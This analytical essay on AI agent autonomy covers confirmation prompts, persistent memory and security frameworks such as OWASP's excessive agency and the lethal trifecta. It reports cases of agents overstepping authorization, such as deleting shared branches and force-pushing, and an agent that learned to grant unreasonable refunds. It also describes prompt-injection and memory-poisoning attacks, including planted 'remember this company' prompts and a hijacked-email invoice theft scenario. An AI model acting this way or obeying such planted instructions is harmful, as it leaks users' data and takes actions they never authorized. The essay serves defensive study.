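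Developers describe the same habits in themselves. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% that they approve by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. Carelessness may be more common than this, since few people like to admit it. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, their attention depends partly on the stakes, which a single rate for all prompts hides. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only be a result of fatigue.

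### The change of default

Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files, unless the user had changed its settings. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on August 14 that auto mode had become the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Users could still switch back, and those who had set a different default kept it.

Jeroen Vonk, a practitioner, had already chosen to use auto mode and accepted responsibility for that decision. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) objects that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Someone who starts Claude Code for the first time gets a notice but may not realize there was anything to decide. However, the old default didn't guarantee careful supervision either, and many users had already avoided most prompts by writing very broad permission rules.

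In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. According to Anthropic's later documentation, Claude Code also starts in auto mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Organizations configured for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Automated runs with no person present do too, and in those runs the system refuses any action that would need approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

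The October extension goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic says its August data are specific to Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products. Mistakes in coding are easier to recover from, for example because earlier versions of files are stored. Auto mode is the default in one version of the browser agent's side panel, but Anthropic advises users of that agent to stay close, or consider approving actions manually, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. This advice is relevant to Version C of the email assistant, which does almost nothing except send messages in its user's name.

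### Whether approval by a model is confirmation

By the definition used so far, the reviewer's approval isn't confirmation, because no person approves the action. Someone might object that this is only a choice of words. If confirmation is meant to prevent harm, and the reviewer stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, insisting on a person seems perverse.

But confirmation also establishes what the user wants, which the automated reviewer has to infer from what she has already written. Suppose version C, with such a reviewer added, proposes Thursday to the supplier. The proposal is harmless and fits the request, so the reviewer lets it through. But the user has promised a colleague on the phone to keep Thursday free, and the reviewer has no record of that. With version B, she would have had a chance to notice the conflict before the proposal went out.

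The reviewer's task is closer to applying the Restatement's test of actual authority, under which an agent has authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act. When the reviewer allows an action, it has in effect judged that the user's earlier words already authorize it. This review can be a very good safeguard, but the user gives no new consent.

A stronger objection is that people delegate approval to each other all the time. A manager who lets a colleague sign off expenses has not seen the receipts, and nobody thinks the approvals are fake. Someone who knowingly turns on auto mode has arguably delegated in the same way. The comparison holds for the decision to delegate, which is an authorization, but it is weaker for the approvals that follow, because the colleague can answer for a bad one and the model can't. Vonk's point about defaults weakens it further, since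 a person who never considered the setting has not knowingly delegated anything.

In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware keys, argues that high-stakes actions should require a person to touch such a key, creating proof of who approved each action. That proof could be useful after an incident, but it wouldn't show that the person understood what they approved. Anthropic's testers could have approved the 910 dangerous commands just as easily by touching a key.

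### What a vague instruction consents to

Programmers keep separate lines of work on a project in "branches", some on their own computers and some on a server they share with colleagues. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The automated reviewer would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Under its rules, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches.

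A user who tells an agent to clean up old branches has presumably consented to deleting some, since that is usually how people clean up branches. But the user hasn't specified which branches count as old or whether shared ones are included, so the agent has to guess the limits of that consent.

Agents often guess wrong about what the user has authorized. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* summarizes two studies of this. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tested three coding agents on 2,208 underspecified requests, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs crossed at least one boundary that the researchers had set. Some agents performed the right operation on the wrong target, such as deleting files from a different server, while others changed the right target but then did more than the user had authorized. Warning the agents about the consequences did not significantly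 reduce how often they went ahead when the target was unclear. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code never went beyond the request when the instructions included a sentence requiring the user's consent, but it did in 17.1% of the comparison runs without that sentence.

People find these cases difficult too. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three judges said whether the user had authorized each of 106 changes that an agent might make in simulated office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. Where there was a majority, it matched the researchers' own answer 92% of the time. So most instructions have reasonably clear limits, but a substantial minority don't specify enough for any reviewer to give a right answer.

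This explains many of the reviewer's failures on the 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. Under Anthropic's current rules, an approval counts only if the user mentions both the action and the detail that creates the danger, for example which branch a force-push would overwrite. Each approval normally covers the action once.

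A strict rule like this keeps agents from reading too much into a casual phrase, but it also makes them ask more questions, which adds to approval fatigue. It therefore makes sense to apply the rule mainly where a wrong guess would be hard to reverse. If version C's user writes "sort out the old suppliers", the assistant can archive their messages without asking, because she can move them back. Before it tells any supplier that the contract is over, it should show her the list of names and wait for her answer.

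## Persistent memory and learning after deployment

Suppose the user reviews the list of old suppliers and replies that one of them must stay. Version C of the email assistant loses that reply when the session ends, and may list the same supplier again next month. Version D, which keeps notes and can rewrite its own instructions, may still have the reply. It may also have kept a mistake it made that day, or a sentence that a stranger put in an email for it to remember.

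### Six places for a system's past

An AI agent's past can affect its later behavior through information stored in six places. These places differ in who can write to them, how long their contents last and how hard those contents are to erase.

| Place | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | How to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The user, the scaffold, the model, and anyone whose text a tool returns | Until the session ends or the scaffold drops it | End the session |
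| Saved notes | The user and the model, and indirectly anyone whose text the model takes notes on | Until someone deletes them | Delete the note, and the material it came from |
| Searchable store | The scaffold, which saves records as the agent works, sometimes for many users at once | Until someone deletes them or they expire | Find and delete every record on the subject |
| Instructions and skill files | The developer, the user and, in version D, the model | Until the next edit | Restore an earlier version |
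| Model weights | Whoever trains the model, or a program that trains it on its own work | Until the next training | Retrain, or return to an earlier copy |
| Traces in the outside world | The agent and everyone else with access | As long as the place keeps them | Often impossible, as with a sent email |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context and loads two kinds of file to carry knowledge over from earlier ones. Users write instruction files, and Claude writes notes for itself based on their corrections and preferences. *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal blog, adds that Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, so a note at the bottom of a long file may have no effect on most sessions.

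A searchable store can hold far more than the model could read at once, so the scaffold picks out a few records that seem relevant to the new request. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three operations on a memory. Formation turns events into records, evolution merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards what seems useless, and retrieval fetches records for the current task. Each operation can go wrong. D could write down the wrong delivery day, merge two suppliers with similar names, or fetch the notes on one supplier while writing to the other.

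Erasing a memory can take more work than creating it. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory the system saved from it. To remove the information, users have to delete both and then check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps for other copies. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A "temporary chat" in ChatGPT can use existing memories if the user allows it, but it doesn't create or update any.

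Memory inside the model is harder to inspect and edit, as *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out. A user can open a notes file and delete the line about Thursday deliveries, but the model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single one stores that fact.

Traces in the outside world can work as memory even if nobody meant them to. In the experiments of *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), agents read and wrote information in their environment without an objective to do so. Similarly, Version C can search the sent folder and find the offer it made last week, so it isn't completely cut off from its earlier sessions even though it has no notes.

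### A test for self-learning

Self-learning means lasting change that comes from a system's own experience, not from a developer's release. This suggests testing whether the system now responds differently to the same new input because of its earlier experience.

The test on version D starts with two identical copies. One handles mail for a month while the other stays unused. Each copy then receives the same message many times in a new session, because a language model's answers vary by chance. If the two copies' answers differ consistently because of the month of experience, D has learned.

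"The same input" has to mean what arrives from outside. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the behaviour of an agent with a memory as

y = π([x; M(x)])

where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of records that the scaffold retrieves for it, π is the model, and y is the output. The weights of π stay fixed, so the model's way of responding to the complete text [x; M(x)] never changes. But the user only types x, and the answer to x does change.

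Both copies also need the same surroundings. If only the used copy of version C can find last week's offer in the sent folder, the two will answer differently, but giving the unused copy access to that folder removes the difference, so C fails the test. Giving the unused copy D's notes would also remove the difference, so D's result depends on where one draws its boundary, as Abel and colleagues would expect. It seems reasonable to count the notes as part of D, because the scaffold saves them to guide D's later behaviour, while the sent folder would exist without any assistant.

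Four kinds of change can pass:

- Retrieved notes pass if they alter the answer. A note that the model reads and ignores doesn't count.
- Saved skills pass when the agent reuses a program or procedure it worked out earlier. In an example from Shao, Ren and colleagues' *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent writes a tool that strips names and phone numbers from customer data, then reuses it on medical data. It leaves in ages and postcodes, which could identify a patient.
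- Self-edited instructions pass, and they can affect every session, whereas a record in a searchable store matters only when the scaffold retrieves it.
- Weight updates pass if the system's own experience drives them. One method that Shao and colleagues studied, Absolute-Zero, has a model set itself programming tasks, attempt them and train on the results. The change would survive the deletion of every note.

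As the medical example shows, a change can pass the test even if it makes the system worse. A user's edit to an instruction file fails the test because it changes the assistant's behaviour, but not through the assistant's experience. Training a company's next model on conversations with millions of users and then releasing it also fails, because the new behaviour comes from a developer's release.

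### Whether remembering a preference is learning

A user tells D to sign her emails with her first name. D saves the instruction and signs them that way from then on, so it passes the test. It may still seem odd to call this learning, because she could have got the same result from a settings menu, and people don't usually say a program has learned something when a user changes its settings.

Hu and colleagues distinguish factual memory, which records what an agent finds out from its users and surroundings, from experiential memory, which makes it better at solving problems as it carries out tasks. The signature belongs to factual memory, since D hasn't become any better at writing emails. If D stops writing opening pleasantries because the user keeps deleting them, it has generalized from several events, which is closer to what we would call learning in a person.

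Both changes meet the definition, but whether the user knows about them matters more to her. She dictated the rule about her signature and will notice if D breaks it. She may not know that D has concluded anything about pleasantries, and the conclusion may be wrong. Perhaps she deletes them only when she is in a hurry.

ChatGPT keeps both kinds of record. It stores saved memories until the user deletes them, but the details it draws from past chats can change as it revises what is useful to remember. A background process called "dreaming" selects these details, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's score for keeping to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. A user who has stated a preference therefore can't assume that ChatGPT has learned it in the sense of the test, which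 depends on what the system does later.

### What persistence adds to agency

Version C pursues a goal until the session ends, and then someone has to give it the goal again. Version D can write down that it is trying to get the supplier's rescheduling fee waived, then continue next week. It still needs a new email, a request from the user or a timer in the scaffold to start the next session. With the note and one of these triggers, D can keep pursuing a goal for months after the user has stopped thinking about it.

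Persistent memory also lets an assistant keep its commitments. Suppose the assistant promises a supplier that it won't ask for another change of date this year. If the user asks for one in a later session, D can warn her about the promise. C might find the promise in the sent folder, but only if it happens to search for it. The same is true of promises to the user. She has little reason to rely on a promise like "I'll check with you before I write to that supplier again" if the system won't remember making it.

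Finally, persistence allows a long delay between an influence and the act it causes. Microsoft (2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A finance director clicks a button to summarize a blog post, and the button also sends an AI assistant an instruction to remember one cloud provider as the best. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare cloud providers, and it strongly recommends that one. Someone who investigated the recommendation by reading only the session that produced it would see nothing unusual.

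### Whether an agent needs memory

Some definitions require memory or learning. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) lists adaptability and learning among five key aspects of "agentic AI" and defines the term partly by continuous adaptation through experience. By that standard, versions A, B and C do not count as agentic AI. Hu and colleagues say only that, according to a growing consensus, agents typically have memory. They note that in 2023 and 2024 some researchers counted a language model as an agent if it could call a calculator, while others also required planning, memory and reflection.

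The claim that an agent needs memory is much more plausible within a task than between tasks. If the scaffold didn't add each result to the text, the email assistant would look up Thursday, lose the answer and look it up again. But C can settle a delivery date from start to finish and then lose all record of it. A person with severe amnesia who answers the door has acted, even if she forgets the visitor an hour later. Lasting memory lets an agent do more, but agency doesn't seem to depend on it.

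It is harder to say whether a system that rereads its own files has memory or only reads about its past, because its model begins every session with nothing from the last one. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* supports counting the files as memory. Drawing on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, it treats traces in the environment as memory if they help an agent decide what to do. It also proves, under a simple assumption, that such traces reduce how much information an agent needs to represent its past. On this view, the model and its files together have a lasting memory, even though the model alone does not.

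In the same experiments, even traces that the agent could only read worked as external memory. Such traces let an agent remember but not learn, since an assistant that cannot add to its instructions is guided entirely by what other people have written. When D rereads a line in its notes, it may also be unable to tell whether the line came from its user, its own reasoning or a stranger's email, a problem that ordinary recall mostly avoids.

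### Planting false memories

In memory poisoning, an outsider puts false information or instructions in a system's memory to influence what the system does later. It often begins with a prompt injection, but the effect outlasts the session. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on behalf of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It lists memory poisoning among the ten main risks and mentions an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini.

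An attacker can plant false records in an agent's memory without direct access to it, just by asking the agent questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called MINJA on agents whose users all share one memory. Someone with an ordinary account words questions so that the agent records a false connection, such as that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records, follows the same reasoning and looks up the wrong patient. The researchers tested the attack on agents for online shopping, health records and general questions, which ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents stored 98.2% of the planted records, and 76.8% of the attacks led to the false reasoning.

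These rates depend on the shared memory, which a personal assistant like D doesn't have. Against D, an attacker would have to take over the user's account or find another way in, such as an email. The rates may also depend on how little the agents already remembered. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a health-records agent, using 50 different wordings. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% against a small Llama model. With six genuine records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and zero. The Llama agent still stored nearly all of the false records, so the genuine ones seem to have outweighed them.

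That experiment used a single pair of patients and two small models, so it doesn't show that a long memory is safe. If the explanation is right, a false record does the most harm when the system has no true records on the same subject. For example, D would be harder to mislead about a supplier it has paid for years than about one that first contacted it yesterday.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memories moved 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. With clean memories, the same agents got 91% to 97% of ordinary tasks right. Entries that came in through tools or other agents did more damage than those that users typed in. A defence that filters stored entries reduced the share of responses affected to 27% overall, but only to 37% at the highest of three difficulty levels.

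Researchers still dispute how realistic such attacks are. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes an earlier demonstration that used malicious web pages, because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory that removes simple duplicates would prevent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving records more readily helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It adds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

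Companies already try something similar for advertising. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Typically, a button offers to summarize a web page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prompt that asks for the summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products, and their fields included finance, health and law.

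Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It also sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But ready-made tools for building these buttons are freely available, and their makers promise to help websites "build presence in AI memory", so there is clearly some demand. Users can check their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognize, but they have little reason to check unless they suspect something.

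### Decline without an attacker

A system can also become less safe through ordinary use. Shao and colleagues call this "misevolution" and found some of it in all four parts of an agent they examined: its model, memory, tools and workflow (how it organizes the steps of a task).

In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on a standard set of software problems and saved the strategies it had worked out to memory. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code, by the test's own measure, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For about a quarter of the requests, the agent now neither refused nor gave a response that counted as harmful, so the decline in safety looks larger when measured by refusals than by harmful code.

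In another experiment, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Nobody had given it the goal of granting refunds. The researchers used only ten test questions at each checkpoint, so exactly how its safety changed over the rounds is uncertain, but the cause is easy to follow.

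They also gave seven leading models invented histories in which a shortcut had always worked. In one, a medical agent had learned to reassure patients and suggest deep breathing, and it then gave the same advice to a patient with a gunshot wound. Several models followed the shortcut against the user's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the invented history. Because the researchers wrote the shortcut into the histories, the test measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one arises.

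The results for tools are harder to interpret because they don't separate the effect of reusing a tool from the effect of writing insecure code. Agents made a tool for one task and reused it in a similar task with a security risk, and on average they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. But each case was designed around a known weakness, and an agent that wrote a new tool every time might have made the same mistakes.

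In a better test of the cause, Zhao and colleagues let agents build up experience only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones, such as dangerous household instructions. All seven models became less safe on every test, although their weights never changed. To check whether the agents were only reacting to a longer prompt, the researchers replaced the remembered experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks the agents carried out.

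| Model | Before | With experience | With other text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made almost no difference, so what the agents remembered must have caused most of the change. The test for self-learning calls for this comparison, and the agents pass it. Zhao and colleagues think the agents became less safe because they learn from successful tasks how to proceed but never when to stop. Consistent with this, agents that retrieved more memories at a time did worse, and none returned to its original level of safety.

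Some of the decline in safety reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the agent had sometimes failed at the harmful task before only because it formatted its output incorrectly, and had since learned the correct format from memory. This accounted for between 18% and 39% of such cases in the household tests, depending on the model, and for fewer in the browser tests. These agents are still a concern for users, but they did not become less cautious.

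### Testing a system that keeps changing

A developer who tests version D before release probably tests it with empty notes. After a month, the user has the same model with a month of notes and perhaps new instructions. The test results therefore describe an earlier system than the one that now handles her mail. A test before deployment would have found that Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests.

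A new release also changes a system, but the developer can test it first, and all users get the same one. D's notes differ from user to user, so a million users would soon have a million slightly different assistants, and nobody could test them all. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, recommends evaluating how such a system changes over time. A fixed set of tests measures the robot at one moment, but the robot partly chooses its own tasks and so influences what it will learn next.

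*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes a standard under which an agent must remain safe after every update, not just pass an initial test. It also describes how an agent could drift away from safe behavior without any obviously bad step. A self-improving agent has to choose which changes to keep, and it usually scores them by how useful they seem. If the score leaves out a safety constraint, the agent may keep a change that violates that constraint. The survey presents this as a possible mechanism and doesn't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

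Checking each update is difficult. In the experiments in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the verdict made when choosing an update matched its results on later, unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Accepting fewer updates made harmful ones less frequent but didn't make the verdicts more accurate. Rejecting updates also causes problems when circumstances change. If a supplier moves its deliveries from Thursday to Monday and D doesn't revise its notes, D will keep following the outdated rule.

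Measuring only how well the agent does its job can hide the problem. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) followed agents that improved their own skills. With one method, they got better at legitimate tasks partly by looking up more information, which also exposed them to more text from attackers. Overall, they became less likely to fall for any given piece of it, but more exposure can outweigh better resistance. In a hypothetical example, an agent that meets hostile text in 20 of every 100 tasks and falls for it half the time makes 10 mistakes. If it later meets hostile text in 40 tasks and falls for it 30% of the time, it makes 12. In the audit, unauthorized changes to financial records increased in all three separate lines of agents that used this method.

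The audit also found that some learned procedures assumed a different action format from the one the deployed system used, so the agent did nothing. This would count as a failure on a test of ability but as an improvement on a test of security.

### Memory as a safeguard

Memory can also make a system safer. If version C offers a supplier too much money and its user corrects it, C loses the correction when the session ends and may make the same offer next week, whereas D can keep the correction. Sunil and colleagues found in their experiment that genuine records protected the agents from false ones, and they suggest that a long memory can be a defence if it contains enough correct examples.

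Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent that remembers refusing will keep refusing. They added records of harmful tasks to the agents' memories, sometimes including refusals and sometimes only completed tasks. Including refusals largely prevented the decline in safety, even when the memory also contained completed harmful tasks. But the agents then did worse on harmless tasks and seemed to refuse too much. An assistant that has learned to be careful about payments, for example, may start to delay routine invoices.

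Shao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, telling the coding agent that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding such a sentence takes almost no effort, but it leaves the model to judge which memories to trust.

A limit that exists only in memory is also weaker than one that the scaffold enforces. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats its own notes and the user's instruction files as context, not as "enforced configuration". To block an action whatever Claude decides, users can use a hook, which is code that the scaffold runs before a tool call. D's user could use a hook to ban payments to new accounts, and the model couldn't override it. She couldn't enforce "be patient with the supplier who always delivers late" this way, because no simple check can recognize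 impatience. That correction has to stay in D's notes, where D may misread it, overapply it or delete it.

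## How the properties combine into a security risk

If an email assistant misreads a supplier's message, a user who checks its drafts can correct the mistake. The same mistake could do her serious harm if the assistant can send mail without asking first and saves its misreading for later use. Security specialists study these combinations assuming that any model will sometimes make mistakes.

### Excessive agency

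OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses "excessive agency" for the vulnerability that lets a system do damage when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The reason for the bad output doesn't matter. The model may have made something up, or an attacker may have injected instructions or taken over another agent that it works with. OWASP gives three root causes:

- Excessive functionality: the system has tools it doesn't need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may choose an extension that can also modify and delete them.
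- Excessive permissions: the tools have more access to other systems than the job requires. A tool for reading one user's files might log in with an account that can open everyone's.
- Excessive autonomy: the system takes high-impact actions without an independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without confirmation.

In OWASP's usage, agency is mainly reach, the ability to call functions and interact with other systems. The third cause adds autonomy to it.

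OWASP illustrates all three causes with an assistant that summarizes incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but its developer chose an extension that can also send them. An attacker writes an email that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP proposes one change for each cause. The last column shows what each change leaves in place.

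| Change | Cause it removes | What is still there |
|---|---|---|
| An extension that can only read mail | Excessive functionality | A login that may allow sending, if another tool can use it |
| A login with read-only access | Excessive permissions | A send function, which the mail service now refuses to carry out |
| The user reviews every draft and presses "send" | Excessive autonomy | The function and the permission, so safety depends on the user's attention |

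Any one of these could have stopped the theft. Even with all of them in place, the hostile email could still inject instructions and distort the summary the user reads.

The first two changes work because summarizing mail doesn't require sending any. What counts as "excessive" depends on the system's purpose. Version C is meant to answer suppliers, so it needs its send tool, and without it would be version A. Its developer could narrow its permissions, perhaps by letting it reply only to the original sender, but would otherwise have to restore the confirmation step. When a job requires a dangerous tool, the developer's main remaining choice is how much autonomy to give the system.

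OWASP also suggests limiting how fast an assistant can send messages, which reduces the damage without removing the vulnerability. A limit of ten messages an hour would slow spam, but it would do little to stop ten invoices from being leaked in a single email.

The three causes don't include memory or learning, and the 2026 edition keeps the same three, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new edition covers persistent memory under prompt injection instead.

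### The move from sixth place to third

OWASP ranks the main security risks of applications built on language models. In its August 2026 list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Earlier rankings relied on the judgment of practitioners. This time, the project tested that judgment against thousands of real incidents, according to Steve Wilson, the list's founder, in OWASP's announcement (2026).

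The practitioners' vote still counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident data for one-quarter, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail for its classifiers to sort them. The project leaders kept the larger weight for the vote so that one noisy year of data could not override the practitioners' judgment. The data can still move an entry when it differs widely from the vote.

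The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says teams defend against it so heavily that few clean attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the same reasoning could explain a low count for almost any risk.

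The vote and the data agreed on excessive agency, according to Invicti and, in OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project. This agreement makes the new rank more credible than a vote alone would, but it is weak evidence of how risky any particular agent is. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the entry rose because agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm. If he is right, incidents could have multiplied just because there are more agents, even if each one is as safe as before. To tell whether agents have become riskier, researchers would need to count the agents in use as well as the incidents.

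### Agency and autonomy in Amazon's matrix

Amazon Web Services' *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* treats agency and autonomy separately, while OWASP combines them. It defines agency as the range of actions a system is allowed and able to take, including what it can modify. Autonomy is how freely the system decides and acts within that range, including whether it needs a person's approval.

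AWS then sorts agents into four "scopes", each with its own recommended security controls, and illustrates them with an assistant that arranges meetings.

| Scope | What the calendar assistant does | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting | None | None |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Recommends a time and sends the invitation once the user approves | Limited | Limited |
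| 3. Supervised agency | Books the best time after the user asks for a meeting | High | High |
| 4. Full agency | Finds in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a time unprompted | Full | Full |

AWS defines agency and autonomy separately, but they rise together in every row of its matrix. AWS says that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, yet the matrix has no row for one. The calendar assistant puts meetings in people's calendars in both Scope 2 and Scope 3. Only the approval step disappears, but its agency goes from limited to high. The email assistant changes in the same way from version B to version C.

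Anyone using the AWS matrix to choose controls would place an agent that could erase a company's databases after one click of approval in Scope 2, next to an assistant that sends meeting invitations. AWS would presumably answer that the scopes describe common designs, and that it advises organizations to decide how much agency and autonomy they want before they choose controls. Four scopes are also easier to use than a grid with a cell for every combination, but a single scale is most likely to mislead when the combination is unusual.

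AWS lists persistent memory among the characteristics of Scope 3 and self-improvement among those of Scope 4, and it warns of memory poisoning. But a version B that kept notes would belong in both Scope 2, because of its confirmation step, and Scope 3, because of its memory.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Another approach is to ask which capabilities an attacker needs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that a system becomes open to data theft when it combines three of them:

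- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Versions B, C and D of the email assistant have all three, because the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send email. Version A lacks the third as long as none of its tools can contact the outside world, which a tool can do without sending messages. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Instructions hidden in tiny type on a web page led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, and a browser agent then leaked them by visiting a malicious site.

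In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within a session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, either through a person's approval or another reliable check.

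Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. Willison liked the rule but objected that it permits one dangerous pair. An agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, an email assistant that sees only the supplier's latest message could accept a higher price. Excluding that pair would fix the problem, but the rule would lose the simplicity that makes it useful.

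Neither list includes autonomy, although OWASP treats it as one of three causes. One reason is that both lists describe what an attack could achieve after manipulating the model, on the assumption that the model can act on its own output. If a person examined every message, the trifecta would be much less dangerous. The Rule of Two reflects this assumption by prescribing supervision when all three properties are present. These properties therefore become dangerous when the model has autonomy.

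Leaving it out is also practical, because a developer can usually tell whether an assistant has a tool that sends data out, but not how carefully its user will read the fiftieth confirmation prompt of the day.

Leaving out memory is harder to justify, at least for a rule that applies to one session at a time. Suppose an assistant reads a stranger's email in a session with no access to private data and saves a note about it. In a later session, it has private data and can send messages, but reads no new mail from outside. Each session seems to have only two of the three properties, yet the note has carried the stranger's words into the session with private data. The rule still works if the developer treats every note that came from untrusted material as untrusted input, but then the scaffold has to track where each note came from.

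### One email and eight assistants

To see how confirmation, memory and self-learning interact, suppose an attacker takes over a supplier's email account and writes to the assistant's user. The message says to forward the last ten invoices to a new address and to copy that address on all future invoices. In every version of this example, the assistant can search the mailbox and send mail, and its model treats the message as legitimate.

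When confirmation is on, it applies only to outgoing messages, as in version B. Memory means notes about each supplier, which the scaffold retrieves when that supplier comes up. Notes that change an assistant's behaviour already count as self-learning under the earlier test, so the self-learning column covers only the ability to rewrite standing instructions, which apply to every session. Harm counts as delayed if it happens in a later session without another message from the attacker.

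| Confirmation | Memory | Self-learning | Immediate harm | Delayed harm | Repeated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off (version B) | If she approves | No | No |
| On | On | Off | If she approves | If she approves a later message | With this supplier, if she keeps approving |
| On | Off | On | If she approves | If she approves a later message | With any supplier, if she keeps approving |
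| On | On | On | If she approves | If she approves a later message | With any supplier, if she keeps approving |
| Off | Off | Off (version C) | Yes | No | No |
| Off | On | Off | Yes | Yes | With this supplier |
| Off | Off | On | Yes | Yes | With any supplier |
| Off | On | On (version D) | Yes | Yes | With any supplier, even if she deletes the note |

Version C's entry for delayed harm holds only if C doesn't read the attacker's email again. The email is still in the mailbox, and if a later search returns it, C may follow its instructions a second time.

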